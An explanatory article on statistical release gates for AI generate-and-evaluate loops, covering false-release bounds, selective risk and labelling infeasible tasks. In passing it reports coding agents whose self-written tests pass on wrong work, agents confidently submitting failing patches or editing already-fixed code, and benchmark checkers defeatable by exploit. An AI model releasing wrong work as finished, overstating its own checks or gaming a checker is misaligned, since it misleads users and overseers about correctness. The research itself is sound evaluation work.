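# Selective release under error control: limiting how often an AI pipeline releases output on tasks it cannot solve

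## The release decision and the probability to be bounded

Selective release means that an automated system releases an output only when the evidence for it is strong enough, and otherwise releases nothing. This has become a practical concern for AI systems in which a language model writes an answer, a check scores it, and the model revises and tries again. At some point such a system must release what it has or give up. If it releases too readily, wrong work goes into use, and if it holds back too often, it is of little use. In statistical error control, one chooses a particular kind of wrong release and sets in advance a limit on how often it may happen.

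In May, Cho and Sun (2026) formulated the release decision this way in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*. Earlier stopping rules relied on signs that the model had settled, such as high confidence, low entropy (word-by-word predictions concentrated on a few alternatives) or a score that had stopped changing. Most were heuristics with no stated limit on how often they would release wrong output.

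### The loop and what the gate receives

Task 74 of MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems with extensive tests, asks for a function that checks whether a list of words follows the same pattern as a list of letters, so that red, green, green matches a, b, b. In their case study, Cho and Sun used 100 tests per problem, 30 visible and 70 hidden. The system runs the visible tests on every attempt, and the share that pass is the evaluator score. The hidden tests serve only to decide afterwards whether a program was correct. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote ten programs in sequence for task 74. Each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, a score of 0.967, but none passed all the hidden tests.

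The program generated in round t is the candidate C_t, and S_t is its evaluator score. The candidates and scores that accumulate on one task form the trajectory. The correctness label Y_t is 1 if C_t is correct, which in this example means that it passes all 70 hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. The pipeline consists of the generator, the evaluator and the loop that joins them.

After each round, a gate on top of the pipeline either releases the current candidate or lets the loop continue. If the gate has released nothing by the time limit T_max (ten rounds in the example), the system abstains. D is 1 if the task ends in release and 0 if it ends in abstention. The gate uses only the task and the trajectory so far, and has no access to Y_t.

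Loops of this kind are in commercial use. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which one model generates output and another evaluates it until the output meets a quality threshold or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives "stop after 5 tries" as an example of such a maximum. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command /goal adds a gate that returns a verbal verdict instead of a number. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. This evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so its verdict depends entirely on what the working model has already put into the conversation. The documentation gives no error rate for any of the verdicts.

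A plain quality threshold of 0.95 would have failed on task 74, because the first program meets it. Requiring a perfect score would have blocked all ten programs, but a program with a perfect visible score can still be faulty. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the candidates that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden ones, depending on the method.

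The gap is much wider where agents check their own work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, software features to build in stages, and withheld the acceptance tests. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. It follows that the agents' own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that were right and about 70% of those that were wrong. The agents chose these tests themselves, so the figures apply to self-checking and should not carry over unchanged to a supplied test suite like the one in MBPP+.

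Repetition makes errors harder to limit because each further round gives a wrong candidate another chance at a high score. A gate that releases output at the first high score is therefore more likely to release a wrong candidate the longer it runs. Better error detection is not enough by itself, because release is a separate decision. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors in language models, points out that a system may detect its uncertainty and still release an answer that should have been checked or withheld.

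### Feasible and infeasible tasks

Sometimes a candidate is wrong only because the search is unfinished. Task 598 of MBPP+ asks for a test for Armstrong numbers, such as 153, which equals the sum of the cubes of its digits. In Cho and Sun's run, the first program passed 26 of the 30 visible tests and was wrong, but every program from the second round on was correct and passed all 30. On task 74, the same pipeline produced no correct program in ten rounds. After the first round, task 598 scored 0.867 and task 74 scored 0.967, so a gate based on those scores would have favored the task that the pipeline never solved.

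Cho and Sun capture the difference with a variable F. F = 1 if the task is feasible, meaning the pipeline can in principle produce a reliable solution, and F = 0 if it is infeasible, however well some candidates score. Nobody observes F directly, so in practice its label has to come from a proxy, such as whether the pipeline produced any correct candidate in a fixed number of rounds.

Feasibility depends on the whole pipeline as well as the task, so a task that one pipeline cannot solve may be easy for another. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, five times each, with the same tools and instructions, so that only the model changed. One bug, matplotlib-25311, prevents a program from saving a chart that has a draggable legend. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed it in all five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed it in none, repeating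 the same search commands until it reached the limit of 250 steps. For eight of the 50 bugs, no model succeeded in any run.

For almost every bug, a given model succeeded in all five runs or in none. This lends some support to treating feasibility as yes-or-no, though five runs are few and some bugs fell in between. An infeasible task may not look infeasible from outside. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and every patch failed. The fix for another bug, astropy-13236, was to remove an unwanted data conversion, but Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. Five fresh starts all failed.

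Whether a pipeline can solve a task depends on the evaluator as well as the model, because the generator revises in response to what the evaluator reports. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* reports a case in which the loop, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revised none of 55 items because every first candidate passed the visible tests. Five of those candidates failed the hidden tests. More rounds would not have changed this result, but visible tests that exposed the faults might have let the same model solve some of those five tasks.

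The distinction between feasible and infeasible tasks determines which errors the gate must limit. An early wrong candidate on a feasible task is not a problem, since the gate can wait for a better one. If the task is infeasible, the gate should abstain because waiting will not produce a correct candidate.

### The target as a hypothesis test

Cho and Sun's safety target is

P(D = 1 | F = 0) ≤ α.

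Given that a task is infeasible for this pipeline, the probability that the gate releases anything at all is at most α, which the operator picks beforehand. The quantity on the left is the false-release probability. With α = 0.10, the gate should release on no more than 100 of every 1,000 infeasible tasks on average. The limit covers the whole trajectory up to T_max, so a gate that kept to 10% in each round separately could still break it. The limit is also an average over infeasible tasks, so a gate that always released on one in ten of them and never on the rest would satisfy it.

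The form comes from statistical testing. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, and ten tosses give nine heads. The null hypothesis is that the suspicion is unfounded and the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.011.

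To turn this into a decision, the tester fixes α, say 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than α. For ten tosses, that means rejecting at nine or ten heads, because a fair coin gives eight or more about 5.5% of the time. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and the test keeps its probability at or below α. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, this test rejects in about 38% of cases and misses the bias in the rest.

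The null hypothesis in the release problem is that the task is infeasible for the pipeline (F = 0). Releasing output means rejecting this hypothesis, so a false release is a Type I error. The default assumption is that the pipeline cannot do the task, and it releases output only if the trajectory provides enough evidence against that assumption. A p-value here would be the probability that an infeasible task yields a score at least as high as the current one. No formula gives that probability for a language model and a set of tests, so the main work in building a release rule is finding a usable substitute.

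As with the coin, failure to reject proves little. An abstention means that the evidence was insufficient within the time limit, and the task may still have been feasible. The "impossible" verdict in Claude Code is the stronger claim that the goal can never be met, and a test built on this target does not support it.

The target also excludes some wrong outputs. If the gate releases a faulty early program on task 598, the release does not count towards P(D = 1 | F = 0), because the task was feasible. It counts towards the selective risk, the probability that an output is wrong given that the gate released it.

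### Why the target needs a companion

A gate that always abstains has a false-release probability of zero. It meets the target for every α and needs no calibration data, but it is useless. Cho and Sun raise this objection and pair the target with a second quantity, the feasible release rate P(D = 1 | F = 1), which is the counterpart of power. It is the probability that the gate releases when the pipeline can solve the task, so it is also zero for a gate that always abstains.

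A gate is useful only to the extent that its feasible release rate exceeds its false-release probability. A gate that ignores the scores and releases output at random on 10% of tasks meets the target at α = 0.10 and has a feasible release rate of 10%. Meeting the target while releasing some output therefore does not show that a gate works.

That amount has a ceiling, which Cho and Sun prove for every possible gate. Compare everything that a gate receives by the time limit on feasible tasks with everything it receives on infeasible ones. The total variation distance between the two, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that feasible and infeasible tasks give to any single event. It runs from 0, when the two kinds of task look exactly alike, to 1, when they never overlap. The ceiling is

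P(D = 1 | F = 1) ≤ P(D = 1 | F = 0) + TV.

Release depends only on what the gate receives, so its probability cannot differ between feasible and infeasible tasks by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the gate's inputs on the two kinds of task. An operator who sets α = 0.10 and wants release on 80% of feasible tasks therefore needs a distance of at least 0.70. When high-scoring failures produce nearly the same trajectories as real solutions, the distance is close to zero, and no release rule that meets the target can do much better than the random gate.

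## Which error to bound

The false-release probability is only one of the error rates that an operator could limit, and a gate can keep it low while another rate is high. In an invented example, a pipeline receives 1,000 tasks, of which 300 are infeasible and 700 are feasible. The gate releases output on 15 of the infeasible tasks, all of it wrong, and on 560 of the feasible ones. On 28 of those 560, the gate releases a faulty candidate although the pipeline could have produced a sound one. In total, 43 of the 575 releases are wrong.

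### Five error rates

The false-release probability is 15/300, or 5%. Limiting this probability to 5% protects people who submit tasks the pipeline cannot do, since at most 5% of them receive output that looks like a solution. This kind of limit suits an operator or auditor who has to approve a gate before knowing how many such tasks will arrive.

The selective risk is 43/575, or 7.5%. It matters to someone deciding how far to trust an output they have received. Cho and Sun call it the most user-facing notion of reliability and the ultimate practical target. They do not bound it directly because the stopping rule determines which candidate is released and the gate's only input is scores. A gate can also lower its selective risk by releasing only the easiest work, so selective risk needs to be read alongside coverage, which is 57.5% in the example. In *Optimal strategies for reject option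 classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study two ways to balance the two measures. One maximises coverage under a cap on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk while keeping coverage above a floor.

The pipeline releases wrong output on 43 of all 1,000 tasks, or 4.3%. This released-and-wrong rate is useful when each wrong output does harm and the operator wants to know how many to expect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) defines its hallucination rate this way, dividing incorrect attempts by all samples, including those where the model abstained.

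One weakness of a released-and-wrong rate is that it falls whenever a system abstains more often, even at random. The same paper therefore tested whether its trained solver abstained on the right tasks, by forcing it to answer every task. On a mixed validation set, 86% of the forced answers to tasks the solver would have skipped were wrong, compared with 58% of the answers to all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. The abstentions were therefore selective, though on LiveCodeBench the solver would have failed most tasks anyway.

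The remaining two rates depend on whether the final output is correct. The final output is the last candidate when the loop ends, whether or not the gate releases it. To compute these rates, we also assume that the last candidate was correct on 98 of the 140 feasible tasks where the gate abstained and wrong on the other 42, and that it was wrong on all 285 infeasible tasks where the gate abstained. The gate then released 43 of the 370 wrong final outputs (11.6%) and withheld 98 of the 630 correct ones (15.6%).

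The release rate for wrong outputs is the share of mistakes the gate misses, so it matters to whoever relies on the gate to catch them. The rejection rate for correct outputs matters to whoever pays for the pipeline, because each rejection discards good work. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) bounds the rejection rate for correct outputs and mentions that swapping the two hypotheses would bound the release rate for wrong ones.

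### The same gate on harder work

Now suppose users bring harder work, so that 900 of every 1,000 tasks are infeasible and 100 are feasible. The gate's release rate for each kind of task is the same as before, so it releases output on 45 infeasible tasks and 80 feasible ones. Of those 80 outputs, 4 are wrong.

| Rate | 300 infeasible, 700 feasible | 900 infeasible, 100 feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Released, given infeasible (false release) | 15/300 = 5.0% | 45/900 = 5.0% |
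| Released, given feasible | 560/700 = 80.0% | 80/100 = 80.0% |
| Wrong, given released (selective risk) | 43/575 = 7.5% | 49/125 = 39.2% |
| Released and wrong, among all tasks | 43/1,000 = 4.3% | 49/1,000 = 4.9% |
| Released, given a wrong final output | 43/370 = 11.6% | 49/910 = 5.4% |
| Withheld, given a correct final output | 98/630 = 15.6% | 14/90 = 15.6% |
| Released, among all tasks (coverage) | 575/1,000 = 57.5% | 125/1,000 = 12.5% |

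The false-release probability stays at 5%, but the selective risk rises more than fivefold, from about one in 13 released outputs being wrong on the easier mix to about two in five on the harder mix. The released-and-wrong rate hardly changes because the gate now releases so little, and an operator who watched only that rate would see little sign of the higher risk.

The release rate for wrong final outputs falls even though the gate has not improved. The gate releases 5% of wrong outputs from infeasible tasks, but 28 out of 70, or 40%, of those from feasible tasks. As infeasible tasks make up more of the mix, the overall rate moves towards 5%. If feasible tasks became more common instead, the rate would rise towards 40%, so a limit that held on the original mix could fail on an easier one. The rejection rate for correct outputs does not change with the mix, since every correct output comes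 from a feasible task.

Coverage is the only rate in the table that an operator can measure without checking any answers, and a drop in it is a warning that more of the incoming tasks may be infeasible. Suppose earlier tests found that the gate releases output on 5% of infeasible tasks and 80% of feasible ones. A coverage of 12.5% then implies that (80 − 12.5)/(80 − 5), or 90%, of the incoming tasks are infeasible. This estimate is reliable only if the gate still releases output at those rates on each kind of task.

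### From false release to selective risk

Cho and Sun's Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on selective risk for a gate that meets the false-release target. It uses four numbers. The share of tasks that are infeasible is π0, and α is the limit on the false-release probability. The feasible release rate is β, and q is the error rate among releases on feasible tasks. If R is the selective risk, then

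R ≤ q + (1 − q) · π0α / (π0α + (1 − π0)β).

The proof begins by dividing the releases according to the kind of task they come from. Let h be the share of releases that come from infeasible tasks, P(F = 0 | D = 1). A release on a feasible task is wrong with probability q, and a release on an infeasible task is wrong with probability at most 1. Therefore

R ≤ h + (1 − h)q = q + (1 − q)h.

Bayes' rule then gives h. Write a for the gate's actual false-release probability. Releases on infeasible tasks account for π0a of all tasks, and releases on feasible tasks account for (1 − π0)β, so

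h = π0a / (π0a + (1 − π0)β).

Nobody knows a exactly, but the target guarantees that it is at most α. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a gives π0 / (π0 + (1 − π0)β/a). A larger a makes the denominator smaller, so h grows with a, and replacing a with α cannot lower it. Putting the result into the inequality for R gives the proposition.

In the example, q = 28/560 = 0.05, β = 0.80, and α = 0.05. With π0 = 0.30, the fraction is 0.015/0.575, or 0.026, and the limit on selective risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.026, or 7.5%. With π0 = 0.90, the fraction is 0.045/0.125, or 0.36, and the limit is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36, or 39.2%. Both limits agree with the table.

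The limit is exact here because every release on an infeasible task is wrong and the gate releases on 5% of infeasible tasks, the most that α allows. If the operator had set α at 10% and the gate still released on only 5% of infeasible tasks, the proposition would give a limit of 9.8% on the easier mix, although the true selective risk would still be 7.5%.

An operator will often want to work backwards, from a tolerable selective risk r to the α that achieves it. Setting the right-hand side of the proposition to r and solving for α gives

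α ≤ β · (r − q)/(1 − r) · (1 − π0)/π0.

If selective risk must be at most 10%, with q and β as before, α can be as high as 10.4% when 30% of tasks are infeasible. When 90% are infeasible, α must be below 0.5%, a limit 21 times stricter. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate's false-release rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 infeasible test tasks, even if the gate makes no false releases in testing.

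The calculation also treats β as fixed, although a stricter gate usually releases less on feasible tasks too. If tightening α reduced β from 80% to 40%, the permitted α would halve to about 0.25%. Only the ratio of the two release rates matters. On the harder mix, the gate must release output on feasible tasks at least 162 times as often as on infeasible ones. On the easier mix, a ratio of about 8 is enough.

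If r is smaller than q, the formula gives a negative α, so the proposition cannot guarantee a selective risk of r, however strict the gate is on infeasible tasks. The permitted α shrinks towards zero as π0 approaches 1, so no fixed α above zero can limit selective risk for every possible mix of tasks. An operator who is unsure of π0 can use the highest plausible value, because the limit on R rises with π0.

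### Choosing between the two bounds

The main argument for bounding false release is that the guarantee can still hold when the share of hard tasks changes. Similarly, a medical test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, does not depend on how common the disease is. The chance that a positive result is right does depend on it, so a test can be reliable for patients with symptoms but misleading when used to screen the whole population. One minus the false-release probability corresponds to specificity, and the feasible release rate corresponds to sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive.

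This stability holds only under what statisticians call label shift, where the proportions of the classes may change but the distribution within each class must stay the same. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) states its guarantee for error rates within each class under the same condition. For a gate, the new infeasible tasks must produce the same distribution of trajectories as the old ones. If the extra infeasible tasks are near misses, with candidates that pass almost every visible test, the false-release probability can also rise. When the number of hard tasks changes, their kind may well change too, so the condition needs checking each time.

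The argument on the other side is that users experience selective risk. They see released outputs and cannot tell which ones came from infeasible tasks. On the harder mix, the gate meets its guarantee, yet 39% of the outputs it releases are wrong. The people who received those 45 wrong outputs benefit little from the gate having stopped the other 855 of 900 attempts at infeasible tasks, though an operator could cite that figure in the gate's defense.

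The false-release target also does not limit q. Suppose 168 of the 560 releases on feasible tasks were wrong, instead of 28. The false-release probability would still be 5%, and the feasible release rate would still be 80% because it counts every release on a feasible task, right or wrong. But the selective risk on the easier mix would be 183/575, or 32%. Anyone who reports the two release rates therefore needs to report q as well.

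*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) compares two similar bounds in image and pattern recognition. The classifier receives some inputs of the kind it was trained on and some foreign ones, which it should reject. The foreign inputs correspond to infeasible tasks, since no answer to them can be right. One bound is a cap on the share of foreign inputs that the classifier accepts. The other is a floor on precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, which corresponds to 1 − h. In the release example, precision is 97.4% on the easier mix and 64% on the harder one. The best rule under the cap does not depend on how common foreign inputs are, which is useful when their frequency is unknown. If it is known, Franc and colleagues suggest that the floor on precision may be more suitable.

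Both models require the classifier to accept a minimum share of familiar inputs and minimise the error rate among those it accepts, which is the counterpart of q. The best rule combines two scores, one for how likely the input is to be foreign and one for how likely the answer is to be wrong if the input is familiar. In a test on synthetic data, the classifier had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. The combined score gave an error rate of 13.3% on accepted familiar inputs, compared with 15.7% for the foreignness score alone. The error score alone could not meet both limits.

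This suggests that, for release decisions, one evaluator score may be a poor basis for judging both whether the pipeline can do the task and whether this candidate does it. A false-release bound addresses only the first judgement.

The choice therefore depends mainly on what the operator knows about the incoming tasks. If the mix of tasks is stable and labelled examples of it are available, selective risk is the better quantity to bound, because it is what users care about and existing procedures can control it. If the mix is unknown or likely to change, the false-release bound is safer to certify in advance. Proposition 1 converts that bound into a selective risk for each plausible mix, but this still requires estimates of q and β from tasks with known answers.

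### The Neyman–Pearson approach

The false-release target treats two kinds of error unequally, as statisticians have long done. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes Neyman–Pearson classification as minimising the Type II error while capping the Type I error at α. A gate designed this way would maximise the feasible release rate while keeping the false-release probability at or below α. Cho and Sun adopt the cap and prove conditions under which their gate releases output on feasible tasks, but they do not derive the gate with the highest feasible release rate.

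The usual alternative is to minimise the total number of errors, which makes the rule depend on the mix of feasible and infeasible tasks. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a single measurement and a desired Type I error of at most 5%. The Neyman–Pearson rule assigns a case to class 1 if the measurement exceeds 1.65. When class 1 becomes twice as common as class 0, this threshold doesn't change, but the rule that minimises total errors lowers its threshold to 0.65, which raises its Type I error to 25.7%. If class 0 stands for infeasible tasks, a gate that minimised total errors would release output on about a quarter of them once they became the minority.

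Capping the Type I error leads to more errors overall. The numbers in this example fit two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 2. On those curves, the Neyman–Pearson rule misses about 36% of class 1, while the rule with the fewest total errors misses about 9%. Over both classes, the Neyman–Pearson rule is wrong in about 26% of cases and the other rule in 14.5%. Accepting the extra errors makes sense only if a Type I error does much more harm than a Type II error. An operator who could put a figure on each harm could minimise the total harm instead. *Imbalanced classification* notes that this approach requires those figures to be known and places no explicit limit on the Type I error.

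The simplest way to set the threshold from data is to choose the value at which the error rate measured on known class 0 cases equals α. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports simulations that chose the threshold by cross-validation, which estimates the error on parts of the data held back in turn. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true Type I error below α. This is roughly what one should expect, since an estimate that is right on average is too low about half the time.

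The paper's remedy, the umbrella algorithm, adds a margin. As restated in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm takes n class 0 cases that were not used to train the score and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score, where k is the smallest number for which the probability of at least k successes in n trials, each with a success rate of 1 − α, is at most δ. The operator chooses δ, the tolerated chance that the true Type I error exceeds α. With 100 cases and both α and δ at 10%, k is 95, so the threshold lets through 5 of the 100 class 0 cases, where the simple method would have let through 10.

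Neyman–Pearson classification normally assigns every case to one of two classes. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, add a third option, indecision, for the hardest cases, so that a classifier can aim for low rates of both errors. A release gate that withholds output could likewise either declare the task infeasible or pass it to a person.

Such a gate would need a different error rate, because Ndaoud and colleagues count errors only among the cases that receive a decision. Suppose a three-way gate faces 300 infeasible tasks, releases output on 15, declares 135 infeasible and leaves 150 undecided. Its false-release probability is 15/300, or 5%, but its Type I error in their sense is 15/150, or 10%. Their calibration method also aims for its error targets but doesn't guarantee them on new data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* adds a guarantee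 by accepting only thresholds that pass a separate statistical check for each class. If the calibration data contain no cases from one class, its algorithm leaves every new case undecided.

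## Deciding which tasks count as infeasible

To calibrate or test a gate, an operator needs tasks known to be infeasible. Because F is not observed, the operator must choose a rule for labelling tasks F = 0, and the bound applies to the tasks that rule labels. If the rule is poor, a gate can meet its 5% limit on the labelled tasks but exceed it on the tasks the operator cares about.

### Four ways to assign the label

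The rule that takes the least work is to run the pipeline k times and label the task infeasible if it never succeeds. Cho and Sun use a form of this rule on MBPP+, where F = 0 if none of the ten candidates in a trajectory passes the hidden tests. The label depends on k, since a pipeline that fails ten times may succeed on the eleventh attempt.

Alternatively, the operator can call a task infeasible if the pipeline's probability of success in a fresh attempt is below a fixed level, such as 5%. This is closer to the idea that the pipeline cannot solve the task reliably, and it does not depend on how many times anyone has tried. However, releasing a correct output can then count as a false release, because the pipeline can still occasionally solve a task that is infeasible in this sense.

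Experts can also read the task and the failed attempts and judge whether the pipeline could have succeeded. They may notice a missing file or a contradictory instruction, which a count of failures would not reveal. But how difficult a task seems to a person does not reliably predict whether a pipeline can solve it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that human reviewers had screened. There were 55 bugs that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed changes to at most ten lines of a single file. Annotators had estimated that a person would need less than 15 minutes for four of the twelve and between 15 minutes and an hour for the other eight.

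Finally, designers can make tasks impossible on purpose, for instance by asking for a feature that the software lacks or by locking the file that needs editing, so the "infeasible" label is almost certain to be correct. However, these tasks may produce different trajectories from the tasks that the pipeline fails naturally. A locked file produces an error message, whereas a subtly wrong program passes most of its tests. A low false-release rate on locked-file tasks is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline rarely releases subtly wrong programs.

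### What repeated failure shows

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of no success in k attempts is (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | No success in 8 | No success in 10 | No success in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 66% | 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

If the pipeline solves a task in 5% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail and the task will look infeasible. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%. It takes 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5% and 299 to rule out 1%, and no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

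How much this matters depends on how many tasks have low but positive success rates. Suppose that, of 1,000 tasks, 200 are impossible for the pipeline, 100 have a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and 700 have a 50% chance. After ten attempts each, about 261 tasks have no success, and the pipeline can solve 61 of those (23%). After 60 attempts each, that share falls to about 2%. Labelling tasks this thoroughly takes many runs, though, because certifying a false-release rate below 0.5% requires about 600 infeasible tasks, as the previous section explained, and 59 labelling runs on each would come to 35,400 runs.

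Evidence on how many tasks fall in this middle range is mixed. Mehta's repeated runs found few such tasks, which would make ten attempts quite informative. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found many more with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Of 1,087 coding tasks, the model solved 379 in all eight attempts, 138 in none, and the other 570, more than half, in only some. An operator using that model should therefore expect it to solve some of the 138 if given more attempts.

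The arithmetic also assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Within one trajectory, the generator revises its earlier work and may keep the same mistake throughout, as it seems to have done on task 74, where all ten programs had the same visible score. An operator may therefore learn much less from ten rounds of revision than from ten separate runs.

### Labels taken from the run being judged

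In the MBPP+ experiment, each task's feasibility label comes from the same ten rounds that the gate evaluates. If the pipeline solves a task in half of its runs, the same task is labeled feasible in some runs and infeasible in others. The resulting error rate is the probability of release given that the run contains no correct candidate. This rate is meaningful because every such release is wrong, but it describes individual runs and doesn't guarantee anything about what will happen if a user submits the same task again.

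The label also depends on rounds after a release, which would never run in actual use. If the gate releases a wrong program in round 3 and a correct one would have appeared in round 8, the task counts as feasible based on the complete recording. The wrong release then counts towards q, the error rate among releases on feasible tasks, and not towards the false-release rate. Raising the limit from ten rounds to twenty could make some infeasible tasks feasible without any change to the gate's rule.

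An operator can avoid both problems by labelling each task from separate runs and then judging a fresh trajectory, though this requires more computing. Some tasks labelled infeasible will still produce a correct candidate in the fresh run, so the operator has to decide whether releasing that candidate counts as an error.

### Failures with other causes

A pipeline can fail every attempt at a task that is within its ability. The instructions may leave out something the adjudicator requires. Someone may already have done the work, so the right output is no change. A missing permission may block the work until a person restores it. Or the adjudicator may reject correct solutions. An operator who labels all of these tasks F = 0 mixes tasks that need a better pipeline with tasks that need a clearer instruction, a closed ticket, a working environment or a repaired test.

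Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, sorted such cases using the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that use a computer's command line. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning that no agent had passed in an ordinary run. The researchers applied a series of checks in a fixed order, and the first that fitted decided the label:

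| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference solution fails | Broken reference | 14 |
| Infrastructure causes at least half of the failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| A preserved artefact shows that the checker can be defeated | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| The reference solution ran at least once and always passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of the above | Solvability uncertified | 21 |

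Of the 125 tasks, 78 kept a working reference route, and the other 47 needed repair or exclusion, or stayed unresolved. Tasks can score 0% for very different reasons. On iron-codex, agents failed all 33 trials even though the reference solution worked, and half of the failed trials used more than 275,000 output tokens. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work.

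The 78 certified tasks are better evidence than a score of zero alone, but that evidence is still limited. For 53 of them, the reference solution had run only once. A passing reference solution shows that the checker accepts that solution, but the checker might still reject another valid one. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also found that agents sometimes spent most of a run on setup and never reached the intended problem. Finally, every agent failed on the 125 tasks, whereas F concerns a single pipeline. Any one pipeline will fail on more tasks than these, and each failure needs the same checks.

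Zhang and colleagues focused their audit on the adjudicator, which in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, is a set of hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each condition in the tests that a fix must newly satisfy could reject a correct fix. When either model flagged a condition, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed from the reference fix in the detail the condition checked. The condition counted as an error only if the tests rejected the alternative and the model that wrote it still judged it a reasonable reading of the report.

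In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the 9B model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A language model judged which alternative fixes were reasonable, so the exact percentages are open to dispute, but human annotators' labels from an earlier project showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. Repairing some of the tasks gave stronger evidence. After the researchers added the missing requirement to the task description, the model's successes on repaired tasks rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no rise. For getmoto/moto-4846, one added sentence raised successes from zero to seven.

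Of the 1,087 tasks in the audited set, 138 (13%) were never solved, compared with 54% of the screened pool from which the researchers drew their sample of original tasks. Because these 138 tasks remained after the audit, they are better candidates for F = 0 than the unsolved tasks in the original collection.

These results also cast doubt on the twelve small fixes that all 19 agents failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute those failures to gaps in architectural reasoning and domain knowledge. The best agent found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but still failed. But Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail, which found that most of them had tests that reject valid solutions. Some of the twelve failures may therefore be grading errors, and only checking their tests could show which.

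### How label errors move the bound

Whether a wrong label makes a gate too strict or too lax depends on how often the gate releases on the mislabelled tasks. Suppose a share c of the tasks labelled infeasible do not belong there, and the gate releases on them at rate b. If the operator tunes the gate until it releases on exactly α of the labelled tasks, its rate a on the truly infeasible ones satisfies

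α = (1 − c)a + cb, so a = (α − cb)/(1 − c).

With α = 5%, c = 20% and b = 15%, the true rate is 2.5%. The gate meets its target, but it is stricter than necessary and withholds some output on feasible tasks that it could have released. With b = 0, the true rate is 6.25%, which is above the 5% limit.

Feasible tasks that failed by chance in the labelling runs usually make the gate stricter, since a fresh run may succeed and score highly. This effect is weaker if the label comes from the judged run itself, because that run contains only failures. Tasks with a blocked environment have the opposite effect. Their scores are often near zero, so the gate never releases on them and looks safer than it is.

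Correct work that fails the hidden tests tends to make the gate stricter, because it may still score highly on the visible tests. If the visible tests have the same fault as the hidden tests, the work will score low and the effect can reverse.

The more dangerous error is when the operator labels an infeasible task feasible because wrong work passed the hidden tests. The task then drops out of the calibration set, and wrong candidates for it are likely to look convincing. Suppose 10 of 100 infeasible tasks drop out this way. If the gate releases output on half of those 10 and on 5% of the other 90, its true false-release probability is 9.5%, almost twice the 5% limit.

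Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of grading error is common. They counted a patch as wrong only if a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. By this conservative standard, 26% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the hidden tests were wrong. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong. Many of those 224 tasks may also have correct patches, so the share of them that is infeasible is unknown. An operator who wants a safe bound should therefore check the tasks graded as solved as well as those graded as failed.

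### Whether agents recognise such tasks

A gate would be less necessary if agents reliably noticed when they should not proceed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FixedBench, a set of 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified that had already been correctly fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases.
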